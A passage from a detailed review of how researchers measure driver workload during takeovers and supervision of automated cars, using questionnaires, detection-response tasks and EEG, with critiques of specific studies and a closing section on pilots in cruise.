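The printed key marks ten items for reversal, and nine of them describe high workload. Reversing those nine makes a high total mean low workload, the opposite of the NASA-TLX. Yet Mosaferchi and colleagues interpret a score of 3.17 as low to moderate workload, and the positive correlation with the NASA-TLX supports that interpretation. Most likely they reversed the low-workload items in their own analysis and printed the key the wrong way round. Anyone who followed the printed key would interpret 3.17 as a workload of about 64 out of 100 instead of 36.

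Item 13 is marked incorrectly, whether a high total means high or low workload. It describes the car's vocal interactions as well designed and as making the journey mentally undemanding, which indicates low workload, but it has the same mark as the nine items that describe high workload. A driver who strongly agrees with it should get the lowest workload score, 1, but gets a 7 under the key. This adds only 6 points to a total that can run from 19 to 133, but it adds 1.5 points to the driver's average on the four-item scale for visual, vocal and tactile demand, a quarter of that scale's range.

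For a high score to mean high workload, a researcher should reverse only items 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 13, 14, 15, 16 and 18. They would also be wise to report the reversal, since readers can't otherwise tell whether a high score means high or low workload.

### Questions about causes

A harder problem to fix is that 17 of the 19 items are about what caused or relieved the workload, rather than how high it was. For example, a driver who had too little time will disagree that having enough time reduced the load, but so will a driver who had plenty of time and would have found the takeover easy even with less. Both get a high workload score on this item, although only the first had a hard takeover.

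Several items also presuppose experiences that a driver may not have had. One is about an emergency stop button that gave the driver a sense of control, but Mosaferchi and colleagues mention no such button in their simulator. The students had to judge the effect of automation on long journeys after a session in which the car never drove itself for more than four minutes. Some of their answers were presumably opinions about automated cars in general.

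Only two items are directly about mental strain, without naming a cause. One is about concentrating on personal activities while the car drove, and the other is about taking back control. The second would be a reasonable choice for a researcher who has room for only one question about the takeover.

Nobody outside the original group appears to have used the AV-TLX yet. The University of Salerno's record of the published chapter, *AV-TLX for Measuring (Mental) Workload While Driving Avs* (Mosaferchi, Villecco and Naddeo, 2025), lists one citation each in Scopus and Web of Science. A useful next study would vary the time budget while keeping the automated drive the same. If the questionnaire works, the takeover score should rise as the time budget shrinks, while the automated-driving score should stay roughly the same.

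### Rating each takeover when it happens

The obvious alternative is to have drivers fill in a form after every takeover. *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator experiment that recruited 37 drivers for 16 takeovers each and had them fill in the NASA-TLX after every one. It produced 560 usable forms from 35 of the drivers. Before each takeover, the car drove itself for two minutes while the driver looked for mistakes, texted, chatted or just monitored the road. The driver then had a time budget of three or seven seconds and had to either get around an accident or keep in lane where the markings disappeared. Each driver met every combination of activity, time budget and road situation once.

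| Condition | Mean workload (1–10) |
| --- | --- |
| Finding mistakes beforehand | 4.39 |
| Chatting beforehand | 4.02 |
| Texting beforehand | 3.87 |
| Monitoring beforehand | 3.06 |
| Accident ahead | 4.08 |
| Lane markings disappear | 3.63 |
| Time budget of 3 seconds | 4.00 |
| Time budget of 7 seconds | 3.71 |

The driver's activity before the takeover had the largest effect on the ratings. Takeovers after monitoring had significantly lower ratings than takeovers after any of the side tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found a significant difference between the two scenes. They concluded that the time budget made no significant difference, though its p-value of 0.051 was just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

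That conclusion is probably too strong. A correlation in the same data just reached significance, at p = 0.049, and the average rating was lower with seven seconds in both scenes and after all four activities. Their test also treated each form as if it came from a different person. Some people give high ratings to everything, and comparing each driver's ratings only with their own would have removed this noise. The effect looks real but small, at about 0.3 points.

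The drivers all seem to have gone through the 16 takeovers in the same order. A fixed order can bias comparisons because people improve with practice, but here every activity, time budget and scene has the same average position, 8.5, so a steady improvement would cancel out.

A bigger concern is that the ratings may also cover the two minutes before the takeover and the manual drive after it. The drivers filled in the form only after they had driven manually for a while and parked in the emergency lane. If finding mistakes is hard work, a high score could reflect that task as much as the takeover.

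Zhang and colleagues also measured the drivers' pupil width, which tends to increase with mental effort. They scaled it from 0 at each driver's narrowest to 1 at the widest. Between the takeover and the end of the hazard, the mean was 0.505 with a time budget of three seconds and 0.532 with seven. The longer time budget therefore appears more demanding when judged by pupil width but less demanding when judged by the ratings, a dissociation between the two measures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with more time took in more of their surroundings. If so, they had more to process, even though the extra time made the takeover feel easier.

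In *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025), drivers answered the NASA-TLX aloud after each takeover while the car drove itself to the next one. In one of the two experiments, 37 people took over with time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. They rated time pressure significantly higher with 4 seconds than with 12, and none of the other five scales differed significantly. The AV-TLX has yet to show this sort of sensitivity. The NASA-TLX ratings were still not purely about the takeover, because the drivers drove manually for 40 to 60 seconds before the car resumed control.

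The other experiment compared two places for the takeover request, a display in the driver's line of sight and a tablet to the right of the steering wheel. Gomaa and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload among 29 drivers. But with the tablet, the drivers gave higher ratings for physical demand (by 0.68 points), time pressure (0.82) and frustration (0.87). Their performance ratings were 0.88 points higher with the line-of-sight display.

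Gomaa and colleagues seem to read a high performance rating as good performance, but on the standard form it means poor performance. If they averaged the six scales without reversing this one, the performance scale offset part of the difference they were looking for. The four differences add up to about 3.3 points with performance reversed and 1.5 without. The lack of an effect on overall workload could therefore be partly due to scoring, a problem similar to the one with the AV-TLX key.

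In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 drivers each take over nine times in a simulator, in three densities of traffic and after three versions of a memory exercise. Right after each takeover, the drivers rated its mental, visual and time demands, and their own capability, for example to react and to change lanes. Subtracting demand from capability gives a score for spare capacity. The score uses both quantities in the definition of workload, although as a difference rather than a ratio.

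The drivers also used a slider to indicate how many more or fewer seconds they would have liked, from −10 to +10, which avoids the ambiguity of the AV-TLX item about time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) report in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* that with a fixed time budget of seven seconds, drivers felt shorter of time in denser traffic. The memory exercise did not significantly affect how much time they wanted, but it did affect their worry about an accident and their satisfaction with their own performance. A designer can use an answer in seconds directly, whereas agreement that enough time "reduced my mental load" is hard to use that way.

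Researchers don't always make clear when people filled in the form. In *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report separate workload ratings for six conditions, in which 18 drivers took over on motorways and in town. The ratings generally rose as the side task changed from listening to music to watching videos and then to summarising news aloud. But they describe six takeover trials "followed by post-trial questionnaires", which could mean a form after each trial or six forms from memory at the end. If drivers filled in all six at the end, they might partly have been reporting which conditions they thought should be harder. Asking about the present avoids this problem, as in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), a Purdue University simulator study in which drivers reported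 their "current level of mental workload" on a single item.

A drawback of ratings taken right after each takeover is that researchers need many takeovers to make good use of them, so they keep the automated stretches short. Zhang and colleagues allowed two minutes before each takeover request, and the Delft drivers in the nine-takeover experiment had only 30 to 60 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to get very drowsy. The takeover that worries Bainbridge comes after a long and uneventful watch, so it can happen only once or twice in a session. Experimenters can still ask for a rating immediately after it, but they will need many more drivers to collect 560 forms.

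## Supervising a Tesla on Dutch motorways: ratings against reaction times

The accuracy of a workload rating depends on how well drivers judge their own state. While a driver is monitoring the car, researchers can check that judgement against the detection-response task, because they have time to collect dozens of button presses. Stapel and colleagues did this on motorways near Amsterdam in 2017. Experienced Tesla users rated supervising the car as far easier than driving it, yet in busy traffic they responded more slowly when the car was driving than when they drove themselves.

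### How the detection-response task works

The driver wears a small button on a finger and presses it as soon as possible after each signal, which can be a tone, a vibration on the arm or a small light. The signals come every three to five seconds, at varying intervals so that the driver cannot anticipate them. A computer records the response time from the start of the signal to the press. Biondi and Jajo, in *Human Factors Assessment of On-Road L2 Driving*, followed the international standard in discarding any press within 100 milliseconds (ms) of the signal. They counted a press after more than 2,500 ms, or no press at all, as a miss. The researcher averages the valid response times over a stretch of driving and calculates the percentage of misses.

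The reasoning is that noticing a signal and deciding to press draw on the same limited capacity as the main task.

Drivers would have to see a light while also watching the road, so a miss might only mean that the driver was checking a mirror. A sound or a vibration avoids this problem. *Age-Related Differences in the Cognitive, Visual, and Temporal Demands* describes an experiment that measured cognitive workload by how quickly participants responded to a vibration, and visual demand by how often they responded to a light. Stapel and colleagues chose a tone over a vibration so that drivers had less equipment to wear.

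ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016), the standard for the detection-response task, is mainly meant for assessing side tasks such as operating a media player. In those assessments, the researcher adds a side task while the driving stays the same, so the side task is the obvious cause of slower responses. A comparison of manual with automated driving is harder to interpret, because automation changes the main task and may also change how alert the driver is.

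The task itself also takes up some of the driver's capacity. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, regard its effect on the driver's performance as its biggest disadvantage. Stapel and colleagues had drivers rate mental demand just before and just after five minutes of the task, and the average rose from 32.4% to 36.9% of the scale, an increase they call measurable yet small. The test statistic they print, F(1,9) = 3.361, corresponds to a p-value of 0.10, not the 0.027 printed beside it, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The five minutes with the task also always came second, so some of the increase may come from having driven for longer. Since drivers did the task in both manual and automated driving, its effect on workload shouldn't bias the comparison unless it is larger in one of them.

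### Sixteen drivers on two roads

Eight of the 16 drivers were Tesla owners from an online forum. One of them was the experiment's safety instructor, who had already watched eight other people take part. The other eight drivers had never used driving automation, not even adaptive cruise control. Everyone drove the same rented Model S, both manually and with Autopilot, its Level 2 system. The safety instructor sat beside them, and the researchers repeatedly told them to stay attentive.

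The busy road was the eastern part of Amsterdam's ring road. Drivers kept to the right-hand lane as much as possible, where they met traffic joining and leaving at 10 to 13 slip roads. The quiet road was a straight two-lane motorway between Almere and Lelystad, and on most drives there the car ended up behind a lorry doing about 85 km/h.

Each driver did four drives, one for each combination of road and driving mode. Each drive had five minutes without tones, then five minutes with about 72 tones. Afterwards the driver filled in the raw TLX. Stapel and colleagues left out tones that came during lane changes, in slow traffic, or while the driver had Autopilot on or off contrary to instructions. This removed about 10% of the tones, nearly all from the ring road.

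Missing data reduced the sample further, to seven owners and eight newcomers for the ratings and six owners and eight newcomers for the response times.

| Road and drivers | Rating, manual (0–100) | Rating, automated (0–100) | Response time, manual | Response time, automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy road, owners | 48.3 | 24.3 | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Busy road, newcomers | 42.6 | 42.9 | 460 ms | 532 ms |
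| Quiet road, owners | 32.0 | 10.2 | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Quiet road, newcomers | 29.6 | 24.7 | 420 ms | 451 ms |

Averaged over both roads, owners rated automated driving 23 points lower than manual driving. Newcomers' ratings fell by only 2 points, which was not significant. Responses were 38 ms slower with automation (p = 0.006), averaged over both groups and roads.

Almost all of the slowing happened in busy traffic, where responses were 64 ms slower than in manual driving. On the quiet road the difference was 13 ms, which is smaller than its standard error of 16 ms. The ISO standard lists 52 ms as the average slowing from ordinary driving compared with not driving at all, so supervising the car in busy traffic added about as much again on top of manual driving.

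Misses did not increase significantly, but with 72 tones a single miss changes a driver's rate by 1.4 percentage points, which is more than any of the differences between manual and automated driving. Heart rate and two measures of its variability showed no effect of automation or of the road, but the sensor was on a finger, where a change of grip on the wheel could disturb it. The eye tracker's software kept crashing and produced full recordings of only two people, so there is no direct evidence of how well anyone watched the road.

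The owners' ratings and response times clearly dissociated in busy traffic, where their ratings halved while their response times rose by 57 ms. The two measures did not conflict on the quiet road, where the owners' ratings fell by 22 points and their responses were, if anything, slightly faster. The evidence that owners slowed is also weaker than the headline result suggests, because the significance test pooled the two groups. Averaged over both roads, the six owners slowed by 25 ms, about half as much as the newcomers.

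### Misjudged effort, boredom or loyalty

Stapel and colleagues think that drivers underestimate how much attention monitoring takes. Experienced drivers steer and keep their distance with little thought, so handing these tasks to the car may free up less capacity than expected. But watching for the car's mistakes is hard to do without thinking. The newcomers' results also fit this explanation, in a milder form, as their responses slowed by 72 ms in busy traffic but their ratings did not change.

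Some of the extra load may have come from the experimental setting. With researchers in the car and instructions to be attentive, drivers may have watched the road more closely than they would alone. Stapel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest that drivers may not count this added effort in their ratings. In that case, the slower responses reflect how much attention drivers gave to monitoring, which could be more than monitoring required.

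Underload could also slow responses, because bored people react late. Stapel and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because drivers did not rate themselves sleepier with automation and did not report the extra effort that fighting off drowsiness would take. These two arguments are weak because they rely on drivers' judgements of their own state, while the researchers' own explanation is that drivers misjudge their workload. A driver's mind can also wander without the driver feeling sleepy.

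The response times are better evidence. If vigilance declined during a drive, responses should have slowed, but they slowed by only 0.1 ms per tone, or about 7 ms over a whole drive, and this trend was not significant. There were no tones in the first five minutes, so a decline during that time would have gone undetected.

The difference between the roads is the best argument against underload. Boredom should slow reactions most behind a lorry on an empty motorway, but the slowing was five times larger on the ring road. This difference just missed significance (p = 0.065), so the effect may not depend on traffic. But for underload to be the main cause, the true pattern would have to be the opposite of the one observed. The theory of malleable attentional resources doesn't explain the slowing either, because it predicts that capacity shrinks by less than demand, so drivers should still have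 had more spare capacity.

Owners might also rate Autopilot favourably because they like their cars, as Stapel and colleagues acknowledge. Consistent with this, the owners' confidence on the ring road averaged 92% with Autopilot and only 68% when they drove themselves, although they had held a licence for 22 years on average. Loyalty could therefore explain part of the drop in their ratings, but not why anyone would press a button later, or why the newcomers' ratings stayed level while their responses slowed. Stapel and colleagues suggest testing experienced users in different makes of car, which would help to distinguish loyalty from a real reduction in workload.

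The best explanation for the results in busy traffic seems to be that the owners underestimated their workload, and loyalty to Tesla may also have lowered their ratings. On the quiet road, they may have been right that the automation made their job easier.

### Other cars and other drivers

Road studies that used only ratings disagree about whether automation reduces workload. In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving* (Kim, Revell and colleagues, 2023), eight people drove three Level 2 cars on motorways and in towns. They rated automated driving as more demanding than manual driving, the opposite of what the Tesla owners reported. Workload ratings were also higher in towns and among the less experienced drivers.

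In *Acclimatizing to automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), nine employees of a car company supervised a Tesla as it followed a lead car on British motorways, in two drives of 32 minutes each. They were new to Autopilot but used to driver assistance and to fast cars. They rated their workload very low, averaging 19 out of 100 on the NASA-TLX. Their ratings and heart rates fell as the experiment went on, which could mean that they were getting used to the car or that they were losing interest. The study had no manual drive for comparison, so the low ratings don't show that automation reduced workload, and following another car on a motorway may be easy even without automation.

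Two larger experiments used a detection-response task in which drivers responded to a vibration. Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, tested 71 newcomers in four makes of car on motorways in Utah. Biondi and Jajo tested 30 people from a Canadian university, average age 22, in a Tesla Model 3 on drives of about 40 minutes. Neither found a clear effect of automation on response times.

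| Study | Drivers | Ratings with automation | Response times with automation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stapel and colleagues, busy road | Owners / newcomers | 24 points lower / unchanged | 57 ms slower / 72 ms slower |
| Stapel and colleagues, quiet road | Owners / newcomers | 22 points lower / 5 points lower | 7 ms faster / 31 ms slower |
| Lohani and colleagues | 71 newcomers | No NASA-TLX | About 14 ms slower, not significant |
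| Biondi and Jajo | 30 newcomers | About 3 points lower | 10 ms faster, no clear difference |
| Kim and colleagues | 8, of varying experience | Higher | Not measured |
| Heikoop and colleagues | 9 test drivers | 19 out of 100, no manual drive | Not measured |

In seven of the eight combinations of car and age group in Lohani and colleagues' study, the average response was slower with automation. The mean difference was 14 ms, almost the same as the 13 ms on the quiet Dutch road. With p = 0.10, their data are compatible with responses between about 3 ms faster and 30 ms slower with automation. They nevertheless describe their result as extreme evidence that automation makes no difference.

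The claim of extreme evidence comes from comparing two statistical models, one with automation and one without. The data were about 5,000 times as probable under the model without it. However, the model with automation also allowed its effect to differ between cars and between age groups, so the comparison is evidence against these effects combined, and much weaker evidence against a small average slowing. The experiment does make an effect as large as 64 ms unlikely under the conditions tested.

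The response times in Biondi and Jajo's study were only three times as probable if automation had no effect as if it had one. This is weaker evidence than they imply when they write that their results strongly indicate unchanged workload. Their participants' ratings, averaged over the six scales and converted to 0–100, were about 34 for manual driving and 31 for automated driving, similar to those of the Dutch newcomers.

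Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled the workload results of 26 groups of drivers, half on real roads and half in simulators. The overall difference between manual and Level 2 driving was 0.04 standard deviations, practically zero, and they conclude that a real difference is unlikely. However, behavioural measures, nearly all response times, indicated slightly more workload with automation (0.13 standard deviations, p = 0.019), while ratings indicated less, though not significantly (0.23, p = 0.093). Opposing results can average close to zero even if both are real, as happened when de Waard pooled different causes of swerving.

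The Dutch study's mismatch between ratings and reaction times may also appear, more weakly, in the wider literature. It is too early to be sure, because only two of the eight behavioural studies found a significant effect of automation, and one of those was Stapel and colleagues' own. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that researchers had left some null results unpublished.

Random measurement error probably does not fully explain such disagreements. In *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* (2024), Lohani, Cooper and colleagues reanalysed their Utah data, comparing each person's results across four visits. With automation on, reliability was 0.69 for response times and 0.80 for heart rate, where 1 would be perfect. They concluded that the measures are reliable but reflect different aspects of demand.

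### Traffic, practice and being watched

Traffic probably explains part of the difference between the studies, but the number of vehicles alone does not. Lohani and colleagues found no significant differences between two Utah motorways, although one carries about 175,000 vehicles a day on four or five lanes in each direction and the other carries 19,000. Amsterdam's ring road may have been harder to supervise because drivers had to stay in the lane where other cars kept merging. Kim and colleagues found higher ratings in towns, which would fit this explanation because a supervisor has more to anticipate there.

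Practice also matters, but owners and newcomers differ in other ways too. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, avoided this problem by testing the same newcomers before and after lending them a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks of commuting. At first, the behavioural results suggested that drivers paid more attention to driving with automation than without it. After practice, that attention had dropped significantly on the simpler of two stretches of motorway. Vasta and Biondi describe what seems to be the same experiment, with 30 drivers, but report that responses were slower with automation and then became faster over time.

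This resembles the difference between the Dutch groups on the quiet road, where automation slowed the newcomers by 31 ms but did not slow the owners. It supports the idea that monitoring on easy roads is less demanding for practised users. That is good news if they have learned where to look, but not if they have stopped looking so carefully.

Response times can't settle this, because researchers interpret them in conflicting ways. Strayer and colleagues treat the newcomers' slower responses as a sign of attention to the road. *Underload on the Road*, a review of vigilance in partly automated driving, interprets the same kind of slowing as a loss of vigilance. It cites a motorway experiment in which responses were slower with automation and slower still in the second half of the drive. Both interpretations could be right for different drives. Vasta and Biondi mention three experiments in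 which response times increased faster over time with automation than in manual driving. In one, a simulator study, the slowing appeared only after 40 minutes. The Dutch drives lasted ten minutes, so they provide little evidence about drivers on long journeys.

Eye movements can help distinguish the two. Biondi and Jajo's drivers looked away from the road ahead for about 4% of the manual drive and 8% of the automated drive. Their longest glances at the touchscreen grew from about two seconds to four, although the researchers had told them not to use it. Some of these glances may have been part of supervising the automation, because the screen shows what it is doing. Even so, a driver who looks down for four seconds on a motorway can miss a car braking ahead and still respond promptly to every vibration. Unchanged response times therefore don't show that drivers monitored the road as well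 as they did in manual driving.

In Stapel and colleagues' experiment, as in Lohani's, Heikoop's and Biondi and Jajo's, drivers were told to monitor the automation and knew that a researcher or safety driver in the car was watching them. Stapel and colleagues therefore describe their result as workload under intended use. When Strayer and colleagues' drivers commuted with only a camera recording them, the car's warnings became more frequent over the weeks, which the researchers took as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. The drivers also did more side tasks over time, but this happened in manual driving too, so automation may not have been the cause. Stapel and colleagues see a risk in the owners' low ratings, because people who underestimate how much attention monitoring takes have a reason to take up side tasks.

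### Why the slower responses are not slower takeovers

These experiments measured monitoring and tried to keep interventions out of the data. Stapel and colleagues dropped tones that sounded while drivers had Autopilot off by choice, and Lohani and colleagues cut stretches in which a driver had to deal with events such as an emergency vehicle. A 64 ms delay in pressing a button gives some indication of the capacity a driver has left just before a takeover, but the driver won't necessarily brake 64 ms later, because a takeover also requires understanding the scene and choosing what to do.

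The tones that Stapel and colleagues excluded may be more informative about interventions. On the ring road, drivers made 45 lane changes while the tones were playing, some manually and some with Autopilot. During these lane changes, owners responded 240 ms more slowly and newcomers 261 ms more slowly, about four times the effect of automation in busy traffic. Both groups also missed more tones, with owners missing 12% and newcomers 19%.

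Like a takeover, a lane change briefly adds to the driver's work, and pooling the tones from a few dozen lane changes was enough to detect the increase. Pooling takeovers would be harder. Drivers usually choose when to change lanes, but a takeover request comes without warning, and many drivers might ignore the button. Researchers would then have to rely on misses, and would need many more takeovers to measure the miss rate precisely.

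## Brain activity under different levels of automation

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's response to a tone. The brain responds within about a third of a second, even when the driver is too busy to press a button. Because EEG doesn't give the driver an extra task, it is in principle a less intrusive test of spare capacity than the detection-response task. However, the response can be weaker because the driver is busy, bored or half asleep.

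### What scalp electrodes record

Nerve cells in the outer layer of the brain change their voltage slightly when they receive signals from other cells. Electrodes on the scalp can detect these changes only when they happen in tens of thousands of cells at once. The recording follows the changes to the millisecond, and researchers analyse it in two main ways.

One way to estimate workload from a recording of brain activity is to measure the strength of the brain's rhythms. A Fourier transform splits the recording into waves of different frequencies, and the strength of the waves within a frequency band is called the band's power. The two bands that matter most for workload are theta, at roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second, and alpha, at 8 to 12. According to *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving*, alpha power falls and theta power rises when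 workload increases. But theta power also rises with fatigue and sleepiness, according to *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, a study of physiological measures of cognitive load, so high theta power could mean that a driver is either working hard or falling asleep.

The other approach is to play unexpected sounds and measure the P3a, a positive wave that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds (ms) after such a sound, mostly towards the front of the head. Researchers take it as a sign that the sound has drawn the person's attention involuntarily. The wave is small, so they play many sounds and average the recordings, which cancels out most activity unrelated to the sounds. They then subtract the response to a familiar beep:

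P3a = average response to novel sounds − average response to frequent beeps

As with button presses, the response should weaken when driving leaves little capacity for anything else, such as a helicopter noise in the headphones.

### Three drives on an old airfield

Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *From Driver to Supervisor*, tested 30 people who had never used an automated car. They drove a prototype based on a VW Golf around a test track. Each person did three drives of about 17 minutes, one manual, one at Level 2 and one at Level 3, in an order that varied between people. During each drive they heard 630 sounds, which they could ignore. Ninety were novel sounds, such as laughter or animal noises, and the rest were beeps.

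The car followed the same route at the same speed at both levels of automation, so the main difference was whether the drivers had been told to supervise it or to relax. The Level 3 drive included no takeover request, but the Level 2 drive included one fault, about seven minutes in, when the safety driver made the car drift slowly to the right. Six of the 30 drivers didn't notice the drift.

| Measure | Manual | Level 2 | Level 3 |
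| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P3a (microvolts) | 1.44 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| Raw TLX | 27 | 29 | 15 |
| Mental demand | 34 | 37 | 19 |
| Physical demand | 32 | 25 | 11 |
| Frustration | 24 | 33 | 20 |

The ratings in the table are converted to a 0–100 scale, on the assumption that the form had the usual 20 intervals. Drivers rated Level 3 as significantly less demanding than the other two drives, which did not differ significantly from each other. (The printed difference between manual driving and Level 3 would be 17.5 points on this scale, but the six separate scales give 12, and so does the printed effect size. The conclusion is the same either way.)

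In Figalová and colleagues' study, the P3a was largest in manual driving and significantly smaller in both Level 2 and Level 3 automation. The researchers had expected it to be about the same in manual and Level 2 driving and larger at Level 3, where drivers should have had the most attention to spare. If the P3a directly measured spare capacity, these drivers would have had the least to spare in the drive they rated as easiest.

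The two measures also responded to different changes in automation. The ratings fell by half between Level 2 and Level 3, while the P3a changed by only 0.13 microvolts. The P3a fell by 0.39 microvolts between manual driving and Level 2, while the ratings hardly changed. The ratings seem to have depended on whether the driver was responsible for watching the car, and the P3a on whether the driver was steering it. Even the physical demand ratings were more than twice as high at Level 2 as at Level 3, although the car did nearly all the steering in both. Drivers may have let a general impression of the drive influence every scale.

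*Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) is a companion analysis of band power and sleepiness in 23 people, apparently from the same experiment. Theta power was lower and alpha power higher at Level 3 than in manual driving, and sleepiness was 0.8 points higher on the nine-point Karolinska scale, as one would expect from drivers with too little to do. Only the workload ratings differed significantly between Level 3 and Level 2, although the abstract reports both lower workload and more sleepiness at Level 3 than in either of the other drives. At Level 2, neither band power nor sleepiness differed significantly from manual driving.

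### Why the P3a shrank

Supervising an unfamiliar machine may have taken more mental capacity than driving, as the slower button presses in the Tesla experiment suggested for busy traffic. This might explain the smaller P3a at Level 2, but it seems unlikely at Level 3, where the drivers were told to relax and their theta power fell.

Figalová and colleagues prefer to explain the result by what the driver chooses to attend to, since outside sounds matter more to someone who is steering than to someone being driven by the car. They cite an experiment in which experienced meditators had a smaller P3a to distracting sounds while meditating, even though meditation is not a state of overload. They also mention that the novelty of being driven may have absorbed people's attention, and admit that they can't tell from their data whether drivers deliberately withdrew attention or lacked the capacity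 to attend.

Underload may also reduce the brain's responses during automated driving. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) had 20 people in a driving simulator press a button for high tones but not for low ones. The P3, a brain wave evoked by the high tones, was smaller in automated driving than in manual driving, and the drivers also rated automated driving as less mentally demanding. The researchers suggest that capacity had shrunk to fit the easier task, as the theory of malleable attentional resources predicts, or that drivers made less effort. The smaller P3 had no visible effect on performance in this simple task. Drivers pressed the button just as quickly and caught over 98% of the tones in every condition.

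Other researchers have found the opposite order. Van der Heiden, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to audio signals during autonomous driving*, tested 18 students in a desktop simulator. The P3a averaged 10.3 microvolts when they looked at a still picture of the road, 7.8 when they watched a recorded drive that stood in for automation, and 6.2 when they drove themselves. This is the pattern that the spare-capacity theory predicts. (The two laboratories processed their recordings differently, so only the order of the conditions is comparable, not the voltages.)

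Figalová and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the difference between simulators and real cars. But Solís-Marcos and colleagues also used a simulator and found a smaller response with automation, although their drivers had to respond to the tones. The difficulty of the manual drive may matter more. The Dutch students had to join and leave a motorway in traffic, whereas the German drivers went round an empty track at no more than 50 km/h. Perhaps both high demand and disengagement reduce the P3a, and the comparison with automation depends on which effect is larger. An experiment could test this by having the same people drive manually on both an easy and a hard road.

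For now, a small P3a is ambiguous in the same way as a high effort rating, because either too much or too little demand could cause it. P3a amplitude is still useful for comparing drives that differ only in the difficulty of a side task, but it is much less useful for comparing levels of automation, which also change what the driver is listening for and how alert the driver is.

### Whether the measures agree

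If each measure is ambiguous alone, combining several might help, provided that they measure the same thing. Lohani and colleagues examined this in their reanalysis of the Utah road data. The table gives their results for driving with automation on.

| Measure | Retest reliability | Correlation with response time, between people | Correlation with response time, within people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
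| Alpha power | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Heart rate | 0.80 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Heart-rate variability | 0.72 | −0.21 | 0.07 |
| Detection-response time | 0.69 | – | – |
| Share of signals answered | 0.62 | −0.63 | −0.33 |

Retest reliability here is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between people rather than changes between visits. Alpha power has extremely high retest reliability, which shows that the equipment works on a real road and that noise isn't swamping the signal. It doesn't show whether alpha power changes with workload, since a fixed trait such as a driver's height would be even more reliable.

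The between-people correlations compare drivers with each other, while the within-people correlations compare each driver's visits. Most correlations are weak, except those between measures from the same instrument. People who responded slowly also missed more signals, as expected, since both measures come from the same button. Heart rate had almost no relationship with response time or alpha power.

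Suppose that workload is a single quantity and that each measure is a reading of it plus random noise. Noise weakens correlations, but only to a limited extent:

largest possible correlation = √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If alpha power and response time both reflected a single quantity, workload, the expected size of their correlation, given the reliability of each measure, would be √(0.96 × 0.69) = 0.81. The correlation should also be negative, because higher workload is supposed to lower alpha power and slow responses. The observed correlation between people was +0.26, so random noise can't reconcile this simple form of the single-quantity theory with the data.

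The positive sign makes more sense if some of the slower drivers were less alert, since alpha power rises when people relax or get drowsy. In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested 48 drivers. After 40 minutes of monotonous automated driving, the drivers' alpha power had risen and their detection responses had become slower and less accurate. Both changes indicated fatigue, so it would have been a mistake to interpret the slow responses as a sign of high task demand.

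Lohani and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a combined score would come from one factor common to all five measures. The estimate was 36%, compared with 67% when they allowed for several factors. The second figure includes the common factor and so can never be lower than the first, which makes the low 36% more informative. Lohani and colleagues see this result as support for Wickens's theory of separate mental resources. However, two of the five measures came from the heart monitor and two from the button, so some of the extra factors may reflect these shared instruments instead of different kinds of workload.

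Workload could still be a single quantity despite the weak correlation between its measures. Resting heart rate depends on things like fitness, so lasting differences between drivers hide any effect of workload. Comparing each driver's own visits avoids this problem, but every visit involved similar motorway driving, so workload may have barely changed. Two good thermometers in a room kept at a constant temperature would also show little correlation. A takeover changes demand far more and might change all the measures together. For ethical reasons, Lohani and colleagues could not stage automation failures on public roads, and they recommend studying such situations when they occur naturally.

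The measures correlate only weakly while operators supervise the automation, which is a good reason not to average them into one workload score or use heart rate in place of response time. These correlations don't show whether the measures would also diverge in an emergency.

### Pilots in cruise

Airline pilots spend much longer than drivers watching automation that rarely requires them to act. In *Enhancing pilot-autopilot collaboration in cruising operations through task allocation*, Yiu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 24 cadet pilots each make three flights in an Airbus A320 simulator: one with the autopilot and automatic thrust control both on, one in which they controlled the thrust themselves, and one flown manually. The EEG results indicated that pilots were more alert and less drowsy when they controlled the thrust than under full automation.

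Yiu, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping pilots in the loop*, describe what appears to be the same experiment. The cruise lasted about an hour, on a route from Hong Kong to Fukuoka. The pilot had to touch a tablet whenever it turned red and played a sound, which happened from time to time.

| Flight | Weighted NASA-TLX | Reaction time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full automation | 24 | 1,008 ms |
| Pilot controls thrust | 30 | 858 ms |
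| Manual | 59 | 991 ms |

Pilots reacted about 150 ms faster when they controlled the thrust than under full automation, and the 6-point increase in rated workload was not significant. *How do the levels of automation in flight operations affect pilots* (Yiu, Ng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in an earlier experiment with 12 cadets. Giving the operator a small continuous job may therefore prevent underload without adding much workload, at least for an hour in a simulator.

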